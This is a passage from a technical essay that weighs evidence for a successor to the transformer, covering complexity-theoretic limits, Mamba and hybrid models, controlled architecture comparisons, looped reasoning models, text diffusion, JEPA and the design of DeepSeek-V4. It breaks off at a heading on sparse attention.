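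The bound also covers approximations whose error is limited to a percentage of each output. However, it applies to the worst possible inputs, and ordinary text may be easier. Duman Keles and colleagues also give a linear-time approximation, but the computation it needs grows exponentially as they make it more accurate.

A successor might not need to compute attention at all, so Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, study the task of finding the two least similar documents in a large collection, where each document is described by which keywords it contains. Under the same hypothesis, no algorithm can solve this in substantially less than quadratic time once there are enough documents. They prove a similar result for finding the most similar pair. They also show that a single attention unit, with small feed-forward networks before and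 after it, can detect whether any pair's similarity is above a chosen threshold, or whether any pair's is below it.

If the hypothesis holds, no future architecture can do everything attention does in much less time. This is a serious objection to the idea that a successor will simply remove attention's quadratic running time. A new design could still use less computation on most work by using attention only when needed, because few questions require comparing every part of a text with every other part.

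### How much a fixed-size memory can copy

Fixed-state models avoid the quadratic cost, but Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a model's memory size limits what it can copy. Once the model has read a text, everything it writes depends only on the state of its memory. A three-bit memory, for example, has eight possible states, so the model can produce at most eight different copies. There are 32 possible texts of five binary tokens, so it can copy at most a quarter of them correctly.

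In general, a memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ states. If there are $D$ possible tokens, there are $D^L$ texts of length $L$, and the chance of copying a random one correctly satisfies

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

One mebibyte is $2^{20}$ bytes, or about 8.4 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so a memory of this size can hold at most $8{,}388{,}608/17$, or about 490,000, such tokens. Each token beyond that divides the best possible chance of a perfect copy by 131,072. No training method can change this limit, which doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

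But this bound is generous for current models. Each recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about one mebibyte of memory. Memory adds up across layers, so 24 such layers could in principle hold about 12 million random tokens. Ordinary text is also easier to compress than random tokens. A model with an average loss of 2 could encode it in about 2.9 bits per token, which would fit roughly 2.9 million tokens into one mebibyte.

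Fixed-state models have trouble long before they reach these limits. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. 300 random letters contain only about 1,400 bits, which suggests that learning to use the memory was a larger obstacle than its size. Better training or a better update rule might therefore help fixed-state models copy better, although neither can raise the limits.

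The counting argument also applies to transformers, which satisfy it by using more memory as the text grows. Jelassi and colleagues show how two layers can copy a text by finding where the most recent few tokens last appeared and writing the token that followed. This works only if the whole text remains available.

### Why mixing the designs helps

The two designs have largely complementary weaknesses, and a hybrid can sometimes do what neither can do alone. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a short computer program. Its five variables each hold a position in a long list of bits. The program swaps the variables' values many times, then returns the bit at the position the first variable now holds.

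A transformer of fixed depth cannot track arbitrarily many swaps in one pass if the complexity classes TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ. A fixed-state model cannot store an arbitrarily long list. In a hybrid, the fixed-state layers can track the swaps, and an attention layer can then look up the bit in the list.

This works only if the fixed-state layers can represent a swap. In Gated DeltaNet, a new token with key $k$ multiplies the memory by $I - \beta kk^T$, where $I$ is the table that leaves everything unchanged and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Merrill and colleagues use $2\beta$ instead. For the key $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta$ at its maximum, the two versions give

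$$I - kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original rule replaces two stored numbers with their average, so the difference between them is lost, while the modified rule swaps them. In a test with 128 swaps, a hybrid with the modified rule was almost perfect, while one without it scored 57%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-Next uses the original rule, so this proof does not explain its performance.

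Other 2026 results support the same division of labour. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the most recent number in a text is how many tokens the model must look back. A fixed-state layer can store the number, and an attention layer that covers only recent tokens can retrieve the answer. A transformer without the fixed-state layer may need its attention to reach across almost the whole text to find the number. These tasks are artificial, and most real questions do not divide so neatly between the two kinds of layer.

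*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compared how well attention and fixed-state models learn a rule from examples in their input. Fixed-state models needed less memory than attention to combine pieces of evidence that were a known distance apart. But they needed exponentially larger states to match attention at finding relevant information by its content.

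Hybrids also have limits. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a lower bound for hybrids with a single attention layer on chained lookups, in which the result of one lookup determines the next. This bound is weaker than the known bound for a single attention layer without recurrent layers, which is consistent with the recurrent layers helping.

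Merrill and colleagues argue that the ability to follow swaps should help a model predict ordinary text because text contains many small tasks, and a model that can represent more of them learns more from each token. Their theory predicts that a hybrid needs less data by a roughly constant factor, while the scaling law's exponents stay the same. Hybrids would then be a useful improvement, but their advantage would not grow with compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to have done so.

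### The argument from human learning

These proofs compare known designs. Another argument is meant to show that a much better algorithm exists, without describing it. People learn language and reasoning from far less text than LLMs do, and the brain is a physical system, so some physical process must be able to learn that efficiently. Flapping Airplanes, the neolab that wants models to need less data, puts the difference at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

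A rough calculation gives the lower figure. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words, or 285 million tokens, by age 20. Some recent language models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 126,000 times as many. To get the higher figure, one has to compare the models with a child of about two and a half, who has taken in only about 28 million words.

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's power comes largely from a learning algorithm that researchers have not yet discovered. People invented language, mathematics and technology without existing text to imitate, and he takes this as evidence that the brain's algorithm differs in kind from the one behind LLMs. He thinks a successor to LLMs might need little data and much less compute than today's frontier models.

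One objection is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while an LLM starts from random numbers. But the genome limits how much knowledge evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Evolution also could not have prepared people specifically for calculus or programming. It more plausibly supplied a good learning algorithm and some useful starting assumptions, which is close to what Byrnes believes. The objection is stronger when applied to how soon researchers will find such an algorithm, because evolution's search took so long.

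People also learn from much more than words. If the eyes supply a megabyte per second for 16 hours a day, a 20-year-old has received about 420 terabytes, more than five times the size of 36 trillion tokens at 17 bits each. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and people born blind learn to speak and reason without it. Sensory experience probably explains some, but not all, of the gap in data.

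The comparison is also uneven because no person learns facts from thousands of subjects and many languages, as an LLM does. Developers use trillions of tokens partly because they have them. People who cite how quickly an adult picks up a new skill are comparing someone with decades of experience to a network that starts with none. It would be fairer to compare the adult with a trained LLM that learns a task from a few examples in its input.

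Learning from less data does not necessarily take less computation. Estimates of the brain's speed vary by orders of magnitude. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, it performs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 20 years, or $2 \times 10^{15}$ for each token of language it takes in. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about $4 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token. The brain may need little text partly because it does far more computation per word. An algorithm that worked the same way would be most valuable where data is scarce, as in robotics or new areas of science, and might not make ordinary language models cheaper.

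Even if these objections accounted for 99.9% of the 126,000-fold difference, a gap of more than 100-fold would remain. The brain is therefore good evidence that a more data-efficient algorithm is possible, and the theorems about hybrids are good evidence that smaller improvements to the transformer are possible. But neither helps predict when a discovery will happen. Researchers have had the brain as an example for as long as they have had computers, so it isn't evidence for a discovery by 2029 over one in 2060. The theorems prove that a design could exist, but not how long people will take to find it or to train it well.

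## Experiments that compare new designs with transformers

Researchers train a new design and a transformer under the same conditions and compare their loss or test scores, because proofs don't show how well a design performs after training. Many published gains shrink or disappear in such comparisons. Most of the gains that remain are a few percentage points on tests.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

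A new design and the transformer it is compared with should be trained on the same text, because better data alone can produce a large gain. They should also use the same amount of compute, even if their parameter counts differ. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, with a baseline transformer. The Switch Transformer had 1.1 billion parameters and the baseline had 223 million, but the two needed almost the same number of operations. The comparison was therefore fair in terms of compute, though the Switch Transformer took up about five times as much memory.

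Tuning effort is harder to equalise. The result of every training run depends on settings such as how far each step moves the parameters. A new design may perform below its best if it uses settings chosen for transformers, but the transformer is at a disadvantage if researchers tune only the new design.

Narang and colleagues used the same settings for almost every design, then tested how much tuning could change the results of one, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat the untuned version. The better of the two lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

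Chance also affects the results, because each run starts from random parameters. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same transformer three times and got average test scores of 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5%. Running each design once could therefore show a gain of 0.3 points even if the two designs were identical. Testing many designs makes a lucky result more likely. If each of 19 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

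Testing at large scale is the most expensive condition to meet. The transformer's lead over the LSTM appears to have grown with compute, so a small test can miss an important advantage. A design can also do well in a small test and then fail at larger scale.

### Changes to the transformer itself

Narang's team, mostly at Google, rebuilt dozens of published modifications to the transformer in one codebase. They trained each version to fill in missing text, then tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most modifications did not meaningfully improve the results. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search designed, had a final loss of 1.863, slightly worse than the baseline transformer's 1.838. A version that replaced attention with dynamic convolutions, a kind of filter that adapts to the text, did worse still, with a loss of 2.047.

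Coding mistakes could have produced the same pattern, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. Six replied, and all confirmed the code was correct.

Most of the changes that helped were small, or added parameters or computation. Several others that helped came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used for their tests, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the software. They concluded that improvements to the transformer often do not carry over to other implementations and tasks.

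Their test nonetheless shows that controlled comparisons at modest scale can identify lasting improvements. The SwiGLU activation function lowered the loss to 1.789, and RMS normalisation, a simpler way of rescaling vectors, lowered it to 1.821 and sped up training. Both are now part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues use as their baseline. Mixture-of-experts models also did well in 2021 and later became widely used.

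Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the comparison with 19 mostly newer modifications. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each modification on 23 billion tokens and kept its computation within 0.13% of the baseline's. Six models had noticeably higher average scores than the baseline across 12 tests. Only two of these gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of designs tested.

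The larger of the two, 0.9 percentage points, came from Softpick. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, Softpick subtracts $1/n$ from each of the $n$ attention weights and sets any negative result to zero. In the earlier example with "Anna", "said" and "she", the weights were 67%, 9% and 24%. Subtracting $1/3$, or about 33 percentage points, from each leaves 34% for "Anna", and the other two become zero. The layer therefore ignores tokens with below-average weights.

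The other, HybridNorm, changes where the network rescales its vectors and gained 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, the team tried three different random starts, and every run failed when the computation broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The problem did not appear in a test at 1.2 billion parameters.

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability. One modification replaced softmax with a function that scored each token separately, so the weights no longer had to add up to one. It raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A scaling law fitted to loss would have made this design look almost as good as a transformer.

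The results are less discouraging than the study's title suggests. Seven of the modifications that scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, some by insignificant margins, also completed training at 3 billion. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, the team trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run went unusually badly, all seven would look better than they are. Some designs may also need more scale or different settings. HyperConnections, which adds extra routes between layers, worked well in a far larger model, according to its inventors, and the Tencent team could build only part of the design.

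These changes all keep the transformer, so none would count as a new algorithm under any of the three meanings. They matter here because a proposed replacement has to pass the same tests.

### Mamba and hybrids at 8 billion parameters

Mamba is a fixed-state model whose memory fades at a rate that depends on the text. Its inventors published it in 2023, and a faster version, Mamba-2, in 2024. Until then, controlled comparisons with transformers had used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, trained on less than a trillion tokens.

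In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, Mamba-2 and a hybrid of the two, each with more than 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same settings. By the $6ND$ rule, each run took about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which would cost about $400,000 at the chip prices and speeds assumed for neolabs. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, and Mamba's two inventors were among the authors.

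Of the hybrid's 56 layers, 28 were feed-forward networks, 24 were Mamba-2 and four were attention. The team chose this mixture after training small models with different shares of attention layers. The loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tasks | 53.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), with five worked examples | 50.1% | 48.7% | 53.6% |
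| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 53.4% | 51.9% | 58.7% |

Mamba-2, which uses no attention, beat the transformer on average but did much worse at exact copying. In one test, the models read a list of names and phone numbers, then had to give one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect on lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest texts it had seen in training. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

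The two models' wrong answers usually shared several digits with the right number, which is consistent with a compressed memory. The models did better when they were told whose number to find before they saw the list, but they still failed on lists shorter than 4,096 tokens. The hybrid did not have this weakness, and a version with further training on long texts found the right number in lists of more than 150,000 tokens.

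Training length also changed the result. Mamba-2 was 17 points behind the transformer on MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens, but only 1.4 points behind after 3.5 trillion. The shorter run had apparently taught it the facts but not how to handle the multiple-choice format, since that run's gap almost disappeared when the researchers left the answer choices out of the prompt and scored the text of each possible answer. The hybrid was also behind on MMLU at first and caught up only after 1.5 trillion tokens. A laboratory that stopped its test early could therefore reject a design that would have beaten the transformer with more training.

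Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer when the input was long. Part of this advantage came from an unequal comparison, because the hybrid's attention layers let several queries share one set of keys and values. A transformer can do this too, but theirs did not. For each token, it stored 1,024 sets (32 in each of 32 layers), while the hybrid stored 32 (eight in each of four attention layers). With the same sharing, the transformer would have stored 256 sets, so having fewer attention layers reduced storage by a factor of 8 rather than 32.

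Two other groups found a similar advantage for hybrids that year. *Jamba* (2024) compared attention, Mamba and a hybrid of the two at 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The hybrid did best at both sizes, although the larger models were trained on only 50 billion tokens. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) used RegBench, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. Mamba did worse than a transformer, while hybrids learned faster and were more accurate than either.

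Hybrids have a smaller advantage on long documents. Waleffe and colleagues found that the hybrid matched or slightly beat the transformer on average across 23 long-text tasks, but it did poorly on three tasks that required combining information from several documents.

### How Mamba-3 updates its memory

Mamba-3, from March 2026, changes what happens to the memory when a new token arrives. In the notation used earlier for linear attention, with $S$ for the memory, $k$ for a key and $v$ for a value, Mamba-2's rule is

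$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \gamma_t v_t k_t^{T}$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives, and $\gamma_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes the new token. The network computes both from the text. Mamba-3 adds a term for the previous token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_{t-1} k_{t-1}^{T} + \gamma_t v_t k_t^{T}$$

Each update in Mamba-3 now blends two neighbouring tokens. Most recent fixed-state models use a separate small filter to do this, but Mamba-3 can work without one.

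Mamba-3 also rotates the contents of its memory by an angle that depends on the token. This helps with state tracking, for example in a simple task called parity, where the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. If every 1 turns a stored arrow by half a circle, the arrow points in its original direction after an even number of 1s and in the opposite direction after an odd number. Mamba-2 can't do this because it can only shrink what it has stored. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

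The last change makes better use of the hardware. When a fixed-state model generates text, the chip spends most of its time moving the model's state in and out of memory. Mamba performs about 2.5 operations for every byte moved, but an H100 could perform about 295 in the time it takes to move that byte. One version of Mamba-3 uses some of this idle capacity by writing four pairs of keys and values per token instead of one. When generating text, it does up to four times as many operations as Mamba-2 in about the same time, but this part of the network takes about twice as long to train.

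### What Mamba-3 gained

Lahoti and colleagues trained models of four sizes, each on 100 billion tokens. The table compares the four-pair version with transformers. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity is better.

| Parameters | Transformer perplexity | Mamba-3 perplexity | Transformer average score | Mamba-3 average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 16.89 | 16.46 | 42.8% | 43.5% |
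| 440 million | 13.03 | 12.72 | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| 880 million | 11.42 | 11.11 | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.24 | 55.4% | 57.6% |

The 2.2-point gain at the largest size is about ten times the variation that Zhao's team measured between identical runs on similar tests, so it is unlikely to be luck. The improvement in loss, converted from perplexity, is only 0.024 to 0.028 at every size and does not clearly grow with size.

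Mamba-3 reached a perplexity of 11.11 with 880 million parameters. The transformers reached 11.42 at that size and 10.51 at 1.5 billion, so by interpolation a transformer would need about 1.05 billion parameters to match Mamba-3. With the same number of training tokens, this implies a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.2-fold for Mamba-3. By comparison, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was already 6- to 8-fold in small experiments.

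A transformer with full attention is still clearly better than Mamba-3 alone at extracting facts from documents. On two tests of this, SWDE and FDA, the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer scored 48.9% and 58.4%, while the four-pair version of Mamba-3 scored 36.3% and 29.3%. A hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer did better than both, scoring 58.5% and 65.9%. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use layers like theirs mainly in hybrids.

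Fixed-state models did better on texts longer than those in training. When the researchers hid a fact in 4,096 tokens of filler, twice the training length, the transformer never found it in the three versions of the test. The basic Mamba-3 found it 88% of the time in the easiest version. The transformer's method of encoding positions may explain its failure, and developers normally train transformers further before using them on longer texts.

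The time savings also appear only with longer texts. In the team's speed test, Mamba-3 and a small Llama model took almost the same time to read and generate 512 tokens. With 16,384 tokens, the Llama model took about seven times as long as Mamba-3.

### How Kimi Linear updates its memory

Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in October 2025, is a hybrid with three fixed-state layers for every attention layer. Its fixed-state layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), corrects what is in the memory instead of simply adding to it. Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, give the basic form of this correction, known as the delta rule:

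$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^{T}$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the memory currently returns for the new key. The layer compares this with the correct value $v_t$ and removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the error. For a key of length one, if the memory returns 3, the correct value is 5 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the memory returns 4 after the update. Linear attention would add the new value to the old one and return 8.

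KDA also reduces the values in its memory table before each correction. Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Qwen3-Next, reduces every value in its table by the same proportion. KDA has a separate rate for each column, so it can keep some kinds of information while it discards others.

Moonshot trained its hybrid model, Kimi Linear, and a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had about 48 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token. The company reported that Kimi Linear did better on most tests and generated tokens much faster on very long texts. From a series of smaller runs, it estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 1.16, close to the rough figure for Mamba-3.

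Lee and colleagues at Stanford tested KDA without the attention layers that accompany it in Kimi Linear. All the models had 374 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens. KDA averaged 46.6% on commonsense questions, compared with 45.3% for a transformer. On six tests that required finding information in a text, KDA averaged 20.3% and the transformer 28.3%. The team was testing KDA as a rival to its own design, so it had no reason to exaggerate KDA's strengths.

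Their own design keeps several memories in each layer and chooses among them according to the input and how well each one predicts the new value. Used alone, its best version found information about as well as KDA. In a hybrid, one version averaged 31.8%, which was higher than the ordinary transformer but lower than the 33.7% of a transformer that gradually forgets older tokens.

The Stanford design gives up parallel training. Its choice of memory depends on what the memories already contain, so the current software has to process training texts one token at a time. As a result, at 1.3 billion parameters, it took about twice as long to train as Gated DeltaNet. But it generated text four to five times as fast as a transformer, mainly because its small memory let the chip process more texts at once.

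Across these experiments, fixed-state layers usually match or slightly beat attention at predicting text and answering general questions, but do worse when the answer is a specific detail from the input. Keeping a few attention layers removes most of that disadvantage. The results therefore support replacing attention only partly, which brings a useful but modest gain in quality.

### Reasoning in internal states

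An LLM that needs more steps usually writes them as text. A network can instead run the same layers repeatedly on an internal state before it answers, so even a small one can take many steps without writing anything.

Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters in two connected modules, both built from transformer layers. One module updates its state at every step, while the other updates after several steps and gives the first a new starting point. An outer loop then feeds the result back in to refine it, up to 16 times.

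Its developers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured 32% on puzzles it had not published.

ARC Prize then changed parts of HRM to find what produced the score. The hierarchy of two modules that HRM is named for contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size scored within about five points when it replaced them. The outer loop mattered much more, and allowing a single refinement raised the score by 13 points. Much of the rest came from training on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles themselves.

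The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, fits that finding. It drops the two modules and uses one network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. The network keeps a draft answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$ for the puzzle $x$, and updates them in turn:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \ \text{ six times}, \qquad \text{then} \quad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

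The model repeats this cycle three times before each check of its answer, and it can check up to 16 times. The three cycles take 21 passes through two layers, which is as deep as a 42-layer network. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than HRM, with about a quarter of HRM's parameters.

Both models learn to solve puzzles, not to write text, so their scores are weak evidence of whether looping would improve a language model. The Universal Transformer is an early looped model that was applied to general language tasks. In the tests by Narang and colleagues, it used about four times as many operations as the baseline and still finished with a higher loss (2.053 against 1.838). But it had fewer than half the baseline's parameters, and looping may be more useful for long chains of logic than for storing facts.

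Pathway, the neolab that wants a brain-inspired successor to the transformer, released the 150-million-parameter model BDH-CQ in August 2026. It scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, about 740 times the cost per task and about 220 times the cost per solved task.

This is not a controlled comparison, although the low price is impressive. Gemini is a general-purpose model that can also write, translate and program, and its price covers a much larger network. Spending the savings on more BDH-CQ attempts could gain the other 68.5 points only if those attempts solved different puzzles and the user could tell which answers were right. ARC Prize's work on HRM suggests a better test: train an ordinary transformer of 150 million parameters on the same puzzles, with the same number of refinements, and compare its score with BDH-CQ's.

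### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models keep the transformer but change the order in which it produces text. During training, the software hides a random fraction of the tokens, from none to all, and the network learns to restore them. To write an answer, the model fills in all the blanks at once, keeps the most probable tokens, and repeats the process for the rest. A 100-token answer might take 20 rounds instead of 100, although each round processes the whole passage.

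LLaDA, a diffusion language model published by Chinese researchers in February 2025, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its developers found that it performed about as well as Llama 3 of the same size on many tests. They also trained diffusion models and conventional ones on the same data, using up to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and got broadly similar scores. At the end of 2025, Ant Group released a version with 100 billion parameters, made by converting a conventional LLM.

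Diffusion models look much worse when compared on loss. A 2024 study by some of the same researchers estimated that they need about 16 times as much compute as conventional models to reach the same loss. This gap is hard to interpret because training a diffusion model gives only an upper limit on its loss, and models with different losses can have similar test scores.

Diffusion has a clearer advantage when training text is scarce. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained diffusion models and conventional models repeatedly on the same limited text. The conventional models soon stopped benefiting from repetition, while the diffusion models kept improving and eventually reached a lower loss. Diffusion training hides different tokens each time, so the same passage gives the model a different prediction task. Developers who run short of new text might therefore switch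 to diffusion while keeping the transformer, though they would need more compute.

### World models that predict representations

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, argues that predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns the visible part of a scene into a vector, and another turns the hidden part into a second vector. A predictor then tries to get from the first vector to the second:

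$$\text{error} = \left\lVert \, p(s_x) - s_y \, \right\rVert$$

Here $s_x$ represents the visible part, $s_y$ represents the hidden part, and $p$ is the predictor. In a video of a tree in the wind, the vector can record that the leaves are moving without recording where each leaf will be. However, both networks could learn to output the same vector for everything, which would reduce the error to zero without them learning anything useful. JEPA models commonly avoid this by making the second network a slowly updated copy of the first.

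Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, has about 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements by predicting the result of each possible action. In laboratories the model had not seen, the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

This is evidence that JEPA works for physical tasks, but the results can't be compared directly with an LLM's. VL-JEPA, a later model from LeCun's collaborators at Meta and elsewhere, allows a closer comparison. It describes images and videos by predicting a vector that represents a caption, instead of the caption's words. It did better than a word-predicting model that used the same image network and training data, even though VL-JEPA had half as many trainable parameters. Both models contain transformer layers,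 so JEPA would change how AI systems learn but wouldn't replace the transformer.

### Nested Learning

An LLM normally stops changing its parameters once training ends. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their test model, Hope, has a memory that changes with every token and can alter its own rule for updating. Several feed-forward networks follow this memory, some updating often and others rarely. The slower ones are supposed to retain knowledge that the faster ones would overwrite.

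The basic form of Hope contains no standard attention, but it still learns by predicting text. The largest version in the original paper had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Its average score on language and reasoning tests was about five percentage points higher than a transformer's. Mamba-3 gained less at a similar size, but the two teams used different tests and baselines, so the difference may mean little. Titans, an earlier model from the same group, scored within about half a point of Hope, which suggests that most of the gain predates Nested Learning.

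### Results side by side

A dash in the last column means the table includes no result from outside the design's developers. Gains in percentage points are not comparable between rows because they come from different sets of tests.

| Candidate | Meaning of "new algorithm" | Largest test described above | Gain over a matched transformer | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 hybrid | Partial replacement | 8.7 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 2.65 points | *Jamba* found a similar advantage for a Mamba hybrid at 7 billion |
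| Kimi Linear | Partial replacement | 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.16-fold in compute | Lee and colleagues tested only its KDA layer, which was better at commonsense and worse at recall |
| Mamba-2 | Full replacement | 8.2 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 1.5 points, but much worse at copying | – |
| Mamba-3 | Full replacement | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.2 points, or roughly 1.2-fold in compute, but worse at extracting facts | – |
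| Hope (Nested Learning) | Full replacement | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | About 5 points | – |
| BDH-CQ | Full replacement | 150 million parameters | No matched comparison | – |
| HRM | Different learning method, with transformer layers | 27 million parameters | At most about 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 | ARC Prize measured 32%, below the developers' 40% |
| TRM | Different learning method, with transformer layers | 7 million parameters | No matched comparison | – |
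| JEPA | Different learning method, with transformer layers | 1.2 billion parameters, a million hours of video | Better captions with half the trainable parameters (VL-JEPA) | – |
| Text diffusion | None of the three | 100 billion parameters, converted from an LLM | Similar scores at equal compute; lower loss when text is scarce | Carnegie Mellon confirmed the advantage with scarce text |

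## What the leading models are built from

Several companies now replace attention in some layers of their largest models, a change that brought modest gains in controlled experiments. Others have kept attention in every layer and made it more efficient. Developers of open-weight models describe these choices in technical reports, while the leading closed laboratories disclose much less.

### What has changed since 2017

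DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, is a leading open-weight model of 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the model retains the transformer architecture. Its layers still have a part that moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, and the model still learns mainly by predicting text.

They nonetheless changed every main part, including the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input. Leaving out the rescaling of vectors, the 2017 version was $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$, where $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F$ is the layer's computation. DeepSeek-V4 carries four vectors per token instead of one:

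$$X_{l+1} = B X_l + C\,F(A X_l)$$

$A$ combines the four vectors into one input for the layer, $B$ mixes the vectors, and $C$ distributes the layer's output among them. This is a version of HyperConnections, which the Tencent team could only partly rebuild for its tests. DeepSeek's engineers found that the original often made training unstable in deep networks. If $B$ enlarged the vectors by 10% in each of 61 layers, they would end up more than 300 times as large. DeepSeek therefore allows no negative entries in $B$ and makes every row and column add up to one, so $B$ can average or rearrange the vectors but can't enlarge them.

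*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which also carries four vectors per token but leaves out $B$. It adds a set of tables with 51 billion parameters that store vectors for short sequences of tokens. The model looks these vectors up instead of computing them, so the tables can be kept in ordinary computer memory and add almost no computation per token.

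*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's next model has similar tables with 196 billion parameters. The model also brings back a form of the 2017 transformer's encoder–decoder layout, which most LLMs had dropped. Most tokens in a prompt skip the full decoder computation, so the model uses 8 billion parameters to process a prompt token and 16 billion to generate an output token.

### Mixture of experts

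In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to some of the layer's feed-forward networks, called experts. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores. Each of DeepSeek-V4's 61 layers has 384 of these experts and uses six of them per token, plus one more expert that processes every token.

Each expert has three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, about 66 million parameters in all. The 385 experts in each of 61 layers hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. A token passes through only seven experts per layer, which hold 28 billion parameters across all layers. Including attention and everything else, the model uses 49 billion parameters per token, about 3% of the total. A model that used all 1.6 trillion for every token would need roughly 33 times as much computation outside attention.

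Ten of the eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared use a mixture of experts, which means they use only part of their parameters for each token. These models are still transformers, because the experts are ordinary feed-forward networks and attention works as before. The technique isn't specific to transformers, since Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed a mixture of experts between LSTM layers in early 2017, months before the transformer paper.

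### Sparse attention

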